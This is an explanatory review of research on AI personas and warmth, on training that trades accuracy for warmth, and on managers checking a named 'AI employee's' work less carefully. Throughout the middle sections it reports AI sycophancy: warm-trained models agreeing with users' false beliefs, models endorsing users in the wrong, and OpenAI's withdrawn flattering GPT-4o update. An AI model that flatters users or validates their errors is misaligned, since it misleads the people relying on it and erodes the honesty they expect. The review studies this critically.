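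The pattern might also be partly chance. Across the tailored and general versions together, warmth reduced the assistant's effect on confidence by only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. The same is true of tailoring, at 1.7 points. Unless another experiment finds the same pattern, the safer conclusion is that neither cue makes an assistant more persuasive.

Warmth made no visible difference to people's decisions. Of the participants who had first approved the budget, 57% changed their minds after talking to a neutral assistant, and the same share did after talking to a warm one. With this many people, the true difference could still be as large as about 11 percentage points in either direction. Neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on trust.

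Many participants changed their minds, which Yazan and colleagues interpret as a tendency to defer to an AI over experts. Their experiment can't establish this, because no participants heard the same arguments from a human. The experts also had no chance to reply to the assistant, so a newspaper column making the same points might have been just as persuasive.

The city was fictional and the dispute was a matter of opinion, so neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer, and people who sided with the assistant weren't making an error. The experiment measures how much influence the assistant had, but can't show whether warmth leads people to follow bad advice.

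It does provide another example of reliance not rising with trust. Participants who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's honesty less but were more likely to reject the experts' budget after talking to it. Agreeable people trusted the assistant more but were less likely to change their decision in its favour. A company that relied on a trust survey would have misjudged which of these users its assistant influenced most.

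### Why the results differ

Some experiments combine many cues, whose effects may cancel out. The human-like design in the six-country experiment included a name, emoji, informal language and slower replies. If people liked the name but disliked the delays, the experiment would show little change. In the Harborview experiment, Yazan and colleagues would have found no clear difference if they had compared only the plain assistant with the warm, tailored one. They would have missed the possibility that warmth or tailoring alone reduces persuasion.

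The type of cue probably matters too. Names, photographs and emoji give users almost no information about whether an answer is right, while other cues do. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI search engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, which made people trust it less and agree with it less often. Saying "I'm not sure" is human-like, but it also gives users a reason to be careful. They also cite research in which explanations that matched a person's own criteria for a decision increased agreement with an AI in two of three tasks. Matching those criteria changed the content of the explanation, whereas tailoring in the Harborview experiment changed only its presentation.

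Hypothetical tasks may exaggerate some effects and hide others. People can easily imagine following Alex when no money is involved, but they might look more closely at the fund if they really had $10,000 to invest. But people who aren't risking anything may also feel little need for reassurance. Yazan and colleagues describe earlier work in which warmth made people more likely to accept an AI's answers mainly when they were uncertain. If that is generally true, studies that use an invented flood barrier or a chat about food would understate the effect of warmth on someone worried about a medical result.

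In the experiment with David, people who saw the adviser as more human-like also trusted it more, but the link was weaker among those who rated their own financial knowledge highly. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with about 0.17 points more trust in the adviser's ability in this group, compared with about 0.25 among people with low self-rated knowledge. Knowledgeable people may judge the advice itself and pay less attention to who seems to be giving it. But because participants rated their own knowledge, the difference may only show that confident people react differently. The weaker link is not evidence that a human-like design affects beginners more, because the design did not detectably change anyone's trust.

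Knowing about AI, which is different from knowing about finance, gave people no obvious protection in the Harborview experiment. People familiar with AI may have been more sceptical of the assistant but more comfortable using its arguments. They may also have overestimated their ability to judge those arguments.

National averages can hide differences within a country. In another experiment that Yazan and colleagues mention, people relied less on a language model when it wrote in the variety of English associated with their own social group. Users may find such a cue false when it comes from a machine, even if the company expected it to feel familiar and therefore trustworthy. Whether a cue seems friendly depends partly on who the user is and whether they think it suits a machine.

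People may also stop caring about a persona once they have seen how well the assistant performs. Cohn and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which participants invested money with a computerised partner that spoke in one of several British accents. They invested more with a standard southern English voice than with regional ones, but only when the partner paid good returns. This finding about accents may not apply to a name or a mascot, but it suggests that a pleasant manner does little for an assistant that visibly performs badly.

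The more recent experiments all measured trust before participants could learn whether it was justified. In the trust game, participants decided how much to send before the chatbot returned anything. People who met David or Alex never found out how the investments performed. These experiments therefore measure first impressions, which months of use could correct or leave in place.

Experience can correct an impression only if users find out when the assistant is wrong. Suppose an assistant gives correct answers 70% of the time, but its friendly character leads a new user, Priya, to expect 80%, and she gives this first impression as much weight as ten answers she has checked herself. If she checks the next 40 answers and finds 28 correct, her estimate becomes (8 + 28) ÷ 50, or 72%, close to the true rate. If she checks only one in ten of those 40 answers and finds 70% of the checked ones correct,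 she will still expect about 77%.

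## Does training for a warm personality make the assistant less accurate?

Training a language model to be warm can make it less accurate, but how much accuracy it loses depends on how the developer trains it. Because this training changes the model's answers as well as its tone, it can make a user's reliance less appropriate even if the user's habits stay the same. Suppose Priya has learned that her assistant is right 70% of the time, and checks its work accordingly. If an update makes it friendlier but lowers its accuracy to 63%, she can see only the change in tone, so she keeps checking as before and now relies on it too much.

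### How developers train a personality

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but doesn't give it a consistent manner, because the text comes from many kinds of writers. In the next stage, called supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example dialogues, written by people or other models, that show how the assistant should reply. If the example replies are cheerful, the model becomes more likely to reply cheerfully.

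After that, the model writes replies to many messages, and people or other models rate the replies. Developers often train a separate model to predict these ratings and use its scores as a reward. Each round of training makes the assistant more likely to write high-scoring replies.

Some developers also start from a written description of the character they want. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of this method in *Open Character Training*. Their version uses a written constitution and synthetic text in which the model reflects on its own character. They report that it shapes a persona more effectively than instructions alone.

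A model can pick up a preference for pleasing answers at any stage of training. People often agree with each other out of politeness, so the text it first learns from contains a lot of polite agreement. The people who write the example dialogues may make the assistant agreeable. Raters may also give higher marks to replies that agree with them, and the model then learns to agree because it is rewarded for doing so.

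Researchers have mostly attributed sycophancy to training on ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy, giving nine comparisons. After training on example dialogues but before training on ratings, the models already had at least 92% of their final sycophancy score. Training on ratings raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by about 4 points on average.

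Yang and colleagues used the models' internals to measure sycophancy, and example dialogues about personas tended to score higher than others. The highest-scoring dialogues often described named individuals and used words such as "glad" and "fun". Ratings may still be part of the cause, because more advanced models that had been trained on ratings generated many of the dialogues.

### An experiment with five models

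Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of training a finished model to be warmer. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models of various sizes on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models seemed warmer.

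The original and warm versions then answered the same questions, all of which had verifiable answers.

| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 points |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%. The original models had been wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average is a better guide for plainly worded questions.

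The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. This is a particular problem for persona branding, because people are more likely to mention their feelings to an assistant that seems to care about them.

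Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues needed to show that warmth caused the errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, included this control for only two models, and the final version added GPT-4o.

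The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those checks would probably have missed the problem. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only slightly, to 7 points. Instructing a model to be warm also tended to increase errors, though less consistently than training did. This finding may also apply to settings like ChatGPT's, which let users ask for more warmth.

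The experiment's biggest weakness is its definition of warmth. The rewritten replies contained more empathy and informal language, but also more "validating language", which is close to sycophancy. A model trained to validate people will probably validate some of their mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence about one common way of making an assistant warm, but weaker evidence about warmth that consists only of kindness and patience. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in ways other than warmth, and that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training.

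### Why flattery pays

Sycophancy matters commercially because people seem to like it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

This figure appears to be in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was 0% by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

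The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

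People who talked to the flattering version came away about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, trusted its ability 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. These percentages compare average ratings, not numbers of people.

A company that tests two versions of an assistant and keeps the one that users rate more highly and come back to will tend to choose the flattering version, even if nobody at the company wants a flatterer. Little of the resulting harm falls on the company. If flattery leads a user not to apologise to a friend, the user is unlikely to blame the assistant, and the friend may not be a customer.

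The experiment probably overstates this incentive. It had no neutral version, so people were choosing between an assistant that took their side and one that condemned them. They may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered. After one conversation, they also reported only their intentions, and nobody recorded whether they returned.

Another of the experiments tested flattery and friendliness separately. In it, 804 people read a reply to an imagined conflict. The reply either supported or criticised them, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Support made people more convinced that they were right, whatever the style, and the style itself had no detectable effect on their judgement. A company could therefore make an assistant sound neutral without making its flattery less harmful. A friendly assistant can also criticise people without its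 tone cancelling out the criticism.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o and withdrew it within a few days. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), explains that the update was meant to improve ChatGPT's default personality and make it feel more intuitive. OpenAI's longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

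The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.6. Two new signals based on what users like each score the honest reply at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. If the developer adds only one, with a quarter of the total weight, the honest reply still wins by 0.80 to 0.68, so a team that tested each signal separately would approve both. But if the developer adds both, each with a quarter of the weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70.

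Several checks failed to stop the release:

- **Automated tests** of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **Trials with a small group of users** suggested that people liked the new version. These trials used thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.
- **Expert testers** did not explicitly report sycophancy, but some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

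OpenAI relied on the positive numbers despite its testers' vague unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The user trials were very unlikely to reveal the problem, because they relied on the kinds of approval that flattery increased in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about personality block a launch, even when user trials look good.

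### Training warmth and accuracy separately

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that Ibrahim and colleagues blamed warmth for damage that the training data had caused. They rebuilt the set of ChatGPT conversations with a larger sample of 15,870 and fine-tuned three small models on it. One version kept the original replies, one made every reply warm, and one fitted the tone to the subject. They also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples closer to the test questions, in warm and fitted versions. In the fitted version, replies were direct for mathematics, professional for medical questions and warm for people in distress.

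The table shows their results averaged over the three models. "Factual accuracy" combines TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, which Ibrahim and colleagues also used. "Honesty" tests whether a model's statements under pressure contradict the beliefs it expresses without pressure.

| Training data | Tone of replies | Change in factual accuracy | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | Original | −6.3 points | −3 points |
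| ChatGPT conversations | Warm | −5.9 points | +5 points |
| ChatGPT conversations | Fitted to subject | −5.8 points | +20 points |
| Examples like the test questions | Warm | −0.6 points | −15 points |
| Examples like the test questions | Fitted to subject | −1.9 points | +2 points |

Training on the original replies reduced the models' factual accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, so warmth can't explain the loss in this experiment. With more suitable examples, warm training barely lowered scores on these tests. This is good evidence that a developer can make a small model warmer without making it worse at recalling facts.

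The honesty results are less favourable to warmth. They varied a lot between models, but in all six comparisons the model with a fitted tone was more honest than the one that was warm about everything. Shi and colleagues emphasise that warmth is not the root cause of unreliability, but their data suggest that warmth in the wrong place makes a model less honest.

Training on the original replies did surprisingly more damage than training on Ibrahim and colleagues' cold replies. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, which fine-tuning may damage more easily. All the models in the cold experiment were larger. Shi and colleagues' data also kept ChatGPT's old replies, whereas GPT-4o had rewritten the cold ones and may have improved them. The tests also differed, as two of Shi and colleagues' three factual tests were multiple choice, which leaves less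 room for a warm manner to affect the answer.

The reply also did not rule out an effect of warmth on sycophancy. The three models it tested already sided with the user about 95% of the time before any fine-tuning, so they could hardly get worse. Fitting the tone to the subject helped only a little, and the best model resisted the user's view in about 10% of cases, up from 4%.

The two teams also disagree about the effect of users' emotions. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions and found that honesty improved in all six model versions they tested. But accuracy on a medical reasoning test fell in five of the six. One model's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. Emotion may affect different tasks differently, and a single reliability score would hide this.

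Instructions alone may affect a warm model's accuracy, without any retraining. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to always be warm, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones, it achieved its best score on that test. But its sycophancy rate stayed at 89% or higher under every instruction they tried.

### Warmth and sycophancy inside the model

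Other researchers have looked for the two traits in a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. They average these numbers over sycophantic replies and over frank ones, and the difference between the averages gives a "direction". In a technique called steering, they add this direction to the model's activity as it writes, which can make it more sycophantic, or subtract it, which can make it less so.

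*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that the directions used to steer a model's warmth and sycophancy overlap. Steering against sycophancy made the model less warm, even after the researchers had mathematically removed the overlap. On this evidence, an assistant that is warm but not sycophantic is possible but hard to produce by steering.

Making an assistant less sycophantic need not make it disagree with users who are right. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering a model's internal activations changed how often it agreed with false claims but barely changed how often it agreed with true ones.

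A persona may even improve accuracy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that steering a model with ready-made directions for characters such as "Skeptic" and "Judge" reduces sycophancy about as well as using directions built for that purpose. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes research in which such personas achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction from purpose-built directions, and the model stayed accurate when the user was right. However, that paper's own search for a direction that controls giving in to pushback failed in two small models, so steering may not work in every model.

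*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes training a model for empathy through a character who is not especially agreeable. A good doctor, for example, can be kind to a patient without agreeing about the diagnosis. The paper found that ordinary warmth training made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, an effect that Ibrahim and colleagues did not find.

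### Measurements from a commercial assistant

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models, so developers' measurements of their current products are valuable. Anthropic, which trains Claude to have a warm relationship with users, examined conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy, based on signs such as whether Claude held its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

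Anthropic then trained a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, on data about relationship guidance. It was sycophantic half as often in that area as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas. This suggests that targeted training can reduce sycophancy in a commercial assistant that still has a personality.

Anthropic built both the model and the classifier, however, and Claude could have become less sycophantic partly by becoming less warm. A developer could check by having users rate the warmth of both versions without knowing which was which, and by testing both on questions where the user is confidently wrong.

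## Do people check a named AI worker's output less carefully?

Most people don't seem to check a named AI worker's output less carefully, though some may. In the main experiment on this question, managers caught about 41% of the planted errors in a set of documents, whether they believed the author was an unnamed AI tool or an "AI employee" called ALEX-3. But managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts caught fewer errors when they thought ALEX-3 had done the work than when they thought the unnamed tool had.

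Even the managers who reviewed the unnamed tool's work missed more than half of the errors. People generally check machines' work poorly, and any effect of a name or job title is in addition to that.

### Checking machines that have no persona

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 students, half of whom had the computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and everyone had instruments that would have exposed its mistakes.

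Students without the computer did better on the events that it got wrong. Those who had it missed about 41% of the problems it failed to flag, compared with about 3% for those who relied on the instruments alone. They also followed the computer's advice about 65% of the time when the instruments contradicted it. Automation bias therefore led to many errors of both omission and commission.

Professional pilots make these errors too. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Afterwards, they tended to "remember" seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. People's own reports of whether they checked a machine's work are therefore unreliable.

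Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on such failures in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that people monitor automation badly when manual tasks compete for their attention, and that both experts and beginners are susceptible. A manager reviewing an agent's report between meetings is in much the same position.

Language models make checking harder in one respect, because they can explain a wrong answer fluently. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that feels right. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult ChatGPT as they worked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer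 to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale.

The first of three experiments had 359 participants. Those without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, but when it gave them a wrong answer, they used that answer 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people without it (77 versus 65 out of 100), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

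The 80% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Shaw and Nave did not record what participants thought before they asked the assistant, so nobody can calculate how often it led someone to abandon a correct answer. The second experiment, with 485 people, gives a better idea of the assistant's influence. With no time limit, people who used the assistant at least twice solved only 20% of the puzzles it got wrong. Participants solved 47% of puzzles without the assistant. But participants chose how often to use the assistant, and the frequent users may have been worse at puzzles to begin with.

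In the third experiment, with 450 people, the researchers paid half the participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. So people can check more carefully when they have a reason to and can see their mistakes, but even these participants accepted most of the wrong answers. Shaw told PsyPost (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*) that the puzzles demonstrate the effect cleanly but do not show everything about how people use AI in everyday life.

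*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also found that feedback helped people tell a reliable model from an unreliable one. Participants discussed five difficult questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, they apparently could not tell the two apart. The model that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time.

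Neither Shaw and Nave nor Jones and colleagues varied a name, a face or any other human-like cue. Jones and colleagues did compare language models with human advisers, and participants followed the models more often (83% versus 65%). This may be because the human advisers, who were other participants, argued less well. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people check an adviser less because it seems human.

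### The experiment with ALEX-3

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested a persona directly in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Wiles is at Boston University, and the other researchers are at a research institute run by the consulting firm BCG. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813.

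Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. The State of Brand, a trade site, gives two examples. One job description required more than ten years of experience for an entry-level post, and one budget included a claim that a contract would reduce costs, although its spreadsheet showed them rising.

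Every manager got the same documents, but the researchers told each one, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool, a human employee called Alex or an AI employee called ALEX-3. Afterwards, managers could request another review. Nearly all did when there was no penalty, so the researchers also offered a version in which managers could lose reward tickets. Those who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI.

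The table shows approximate results, calculated from the paper's estimates. The last three columns cover only managers whose organisations list AI agents on a chart.

| | All: AI tool | All: human Alex | All: ALEX-3 | AI on chart: AI tool | AI on chart: human Alex | AI on chart: ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 41% | 41% | 41% | 37% | 42% | 30% |
| Combined accuracy score | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
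| Asked for a review that might cost them | 46% | 45% | 48% | 50% | 36% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | 56% | 58% | 51% | 57% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | 0% | 17% | 19% | 0% | 27% |

The combined score, called F1, also penalises false alarms. Suppose a manager flags ten passages in documents with 20 planted errors, and seven of the flags are correct. The manager has caught 35% of the errors, and 70% of the flags are correct, so the score is 2 × 0.35 × 0.70 ÷ (0.35 + 0.70), or 0.47.

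Across all the managers, the ALEX-3 label had no statistically detectable effect on errors caught, requests for review or responsibility. About 89% of those in the ALEX-3 group correctly identified the author afterwards, so the result wasn't due to managers missing the label. Compared with the tool label, the ALEX-3 label could still have raised or lowered the share of errors caught by about four percentage points on average, but a much larger effect is unlikely.

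### Why some reports give 16% and others 18%

Wiles and colleagues report a 16% drop in "error catching" in their paper's abstract. This refers to the combined accuracy score, which fell by 0.07 points from a starting level of 0.44 among managers with AI on their organisation charts.

BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* instead reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors. This seems to be based on the share of errors caught, without the penalty for false alarms. In the March 2026 draft of the paper, that share fell from 37% to 30% in the same subgroup, a relative drop of 19%. The draft doesn't include the 18% figure, which probably comes from a slightly different version of the same calculation.

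The 16% and 18% drops in errors caught describe only managers at companies with AI on the org chart, which matters much more than the difference between the two figures. Across all the managers in the experiment, the drop was under 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. BCG's summary refers to a study of more than 1,200 managers without mentioning the subgroup, and O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, also reports the 18% as if it applied to everyone. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) correctly explains that the stated author generally made little difference and that the effect appeared at companies with AI on the chart.

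### How reliable the subgroup result is

Wiles and colleagues expected the label to matter only where people take it seriously. A manager whose company has no AI employees may treat ALEX-3 as fictional in a survey, while a manager who already works with such an agent knows how the company treats it. If they are right, the effect could become more common as more companies put agents on their org charts.

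The result could also be partly chance. If 23% of the 813 managers had AI on their charts, each group included only about 60 such managers. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the label's true effect on their combined score could range from almost nothing to a drop of 0.13. Even if the true drop is 0.07, another experiment of the same size would have only about a 50% chance of detecting it.

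If the label affected managers with and without AI on their charts equally, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 3% of the time for accuracy, about 0.4% for requests for review, and 6% to 8% for responsibility. The evidence is therefore weakest for the finding that managers shifted blame to the AI, even though that finding explains the other two.

Researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one of them. Wiles and colleagues also split the managers by how often they used AI, whether they worked in technology and how large their company was, and none of those splits produced the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the organisation chart is just a proxy for enthusiasm about AI or company size. But outsiders can't tell whether the researchers planned the chart split in advance, because the public part of the study's registration,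 *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), doesn't mention it and the full analysis plan is not public.

The results for human Alex are another reason for caution. Managers in the subgroup asked for another review of Alex's drafts about 14 percentage points less often than they did for the tool's, while other managers asked slightly more often. Having AI on the chart shouldn't affect how a manager treats a human's work, but results from groups this small can vary a lot by chance. The paper uses a comparison with human Alex as a further check on the ALEX-3 result, but its statistical model assumes that the human label has the same effect at both kinds of company, so the check produces exactly the same estimates and adds no independent evidence.

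Managers with AI on their charts differed from the others in ways that could matter. They were more often middle managers and more often worked at very large companies. More of them also said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% versus 59%), although they caught slightly fewer errors than other managers when they thought a tool had written the documents. Because the label was randomly assigned, it probably caused any real difference within the subgroup. But companies chose whether to put an agent on the chart, so the result does not show that doing so makes managers careless.

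A larger experiment could settle much of this. It would need about 140 managers per label, all from companies that list AI on their org charts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.07 in the combined score. Detecting a drop half as large would take about 550 per label.

### A name, a job and six months of service

The experiment can't show whether the name mattered, because the researchers changed several other things along with it. Managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with a generative AI tool they had "recently started" using. Managers in the other AI group read that ALEX-3, their AI employee, had drafted the documents, and that it had joined their team six months earlier, reported to them and appeared on the department's organisation chart.

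A sensible manager might check a new tool more closely than an assistant that had worked for six months without trouble. People may also check their own draft more carefully than somebody else's. Either tendency could explain a difference in checking between the groups, even if the name had no effect.

Wiles thinks the name can contribute. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she compares AI to a spreadsheet. Someone who finds an error in a spreadsheet usually thinks they made a mistake, but someone who calls the spreadsheet Steve may start to think that Steve made it. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that a manager described something similar to the researchers. When something goes wrong at the manager's company, people ask why Kevin, its AI agent, made a mistake. These are good illustrations of how a name could shift blame, but an interview can't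 establish whether people at that company would check more carefully if Kevin had no name.

To isolate the effect of the name, researchers could describe the same AI to managers as a tool or an employee, with or without a name. In all four versions, the AI would have written the drafts and been in use for six months. If managers caught fewer errors only when the AI was described as an employee, a company could keep the name and stop calling it an employee.

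The AI worker in the experiment, ALEX-3, also differs from the characters that OpenAI and Meta sell. Its name sounds like a machine's, it had no face, voice or temperament, and managers never exchanged messages with it. The results are therefore more informative about job titles and organisation charts than about friendly characters. A character that talks to its user every day could have a larger effect on checking, or a smaller one if the user has seen it make mistakes.

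### Asking somebody else to check

In the subgroup, 72% of managers asked for another review of ALEX-3's work despite the possible cost, compared with 50% for the tool. In *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, calls this "passing the buck" because it creates work for a colleague.

But many of the managers were right to ask for help, which is safer than signing off on work they had checked badly. Most had missed more than half of the errors, and the reward scheme paid them to request help in that case. By the paper's estimates, about 51% of managers in the subgroup made the decision that suited their performance with the tool, compared with 68% with ALEX-3.

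Extra reviews might make up for the missed errors. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the errors the first one missed. With the tool, the first manager catches 37% of the errors and requests a second review half the time, so together they catch about 49%. With ALEX-3, the first manager catches only 30% but requests a second review 72% of the time, so the total is also about 49%. The company gets the same quality but pays for 22 more reviews per 100 sets of documents. If the second reviewer also checks less carefully after hearing that ALEX-3 did the work, and catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total drops to about 45%.

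Second reviewers may add less than this. In another flight-simulation study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the automation had not flagged, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. The crews worked together in real time. A second reviewer in an office reads the document separately and may be more independent, but could be less careful if they assume the first manager has already checked the figures.

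### Less checking without more trust

According to several reports of the research, treating AI as an employee reduced trust. This seems to count against the obvious explanation for the missed errors, that managers trusted ALEX-3 more than the tool. Rogelberg reports that managers who reviewed the AI employee's documents had 10% lower trust in how AI would be used at work and 7% more concern about losing jobs to it. A summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also lists an erosion of trust among the randomised experiment's findings.

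In the paper, however, the trust result comes from a survey that managers completed before the experiment. Managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee were more likely to say that their company's way of talking about AI reduced their trust in how the company would use it. They also worried more about their jobs. These are correlations, and leaders who talk this way may also be more likely to be planning staff cuts. In the experiment, the ALEX-3 label had no detectable effect on job worries. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) describes a related result more carefully, linking managers' uncertainty about their professional identity to how their leaders talk about AI.

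So less trust is compatible with less checking. The survey measured trust in an employer's plans for AI, and a manager can distrust those plans while believing the AI is good at drafting budgets. Fear of being replaced may even be strongest among people who think the AI does the job well.

Two other results suggest that managers didn't check less because they had more confidence in ALEX-3. They were no more confident about signing off ALEX-3's documents than the tool's. Managers in the subgroup also asked for more reviews of ALEX-3's work, though they would presumably have asked for fewer if they had trusted it more.

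A shift in responsibility fits these results better. Managers in the subgroup assigned themselves 42% of the responsibility when ALEX-3 had written the documents, compared with 51% when the tool had written them, and most of the difference went to the AI. Wiles told HRD that the managers did not necessarily think ALEX-3's work was good, and summed up their attitude as "it's already not my job". A company can discipline or retrain a human subordinate who takes some of the blame, but it can't discipline ALEX-3, so responsibility that a manager hands to the AI may end up with nobody.

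This explanation is plausible but unproven. Managers assigned responsibility after reviewing the documents, so those who knew they had done a poor job may have blamed the AI to excuse themselves. The older research on pilots doesn't establish cause either. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But trying to make pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Conscientious pilots may both feel responsible and check more, without one causing the other.

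People could also check less without being biased. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who weighs the effort of checking against the personal benefit, and shows that this worker may rationally check less than the employer would like. In this model, small differences between workers can lead to very different behaviour.

An invented example shows how a shift in responsibility could have this effect. Suppose ten more minutes of checking would find a $1,000 error one time in 20, so the check is worth $50 to the company. A manager who feels 51% responsible acts as if it were worth $25.50, and one who feels 42% responsible acts as if it were worth $21. If both value ten minutes of their time at $23, the first keeps checking and the second stops, even though they have the same opinion of the AI's accuracy.

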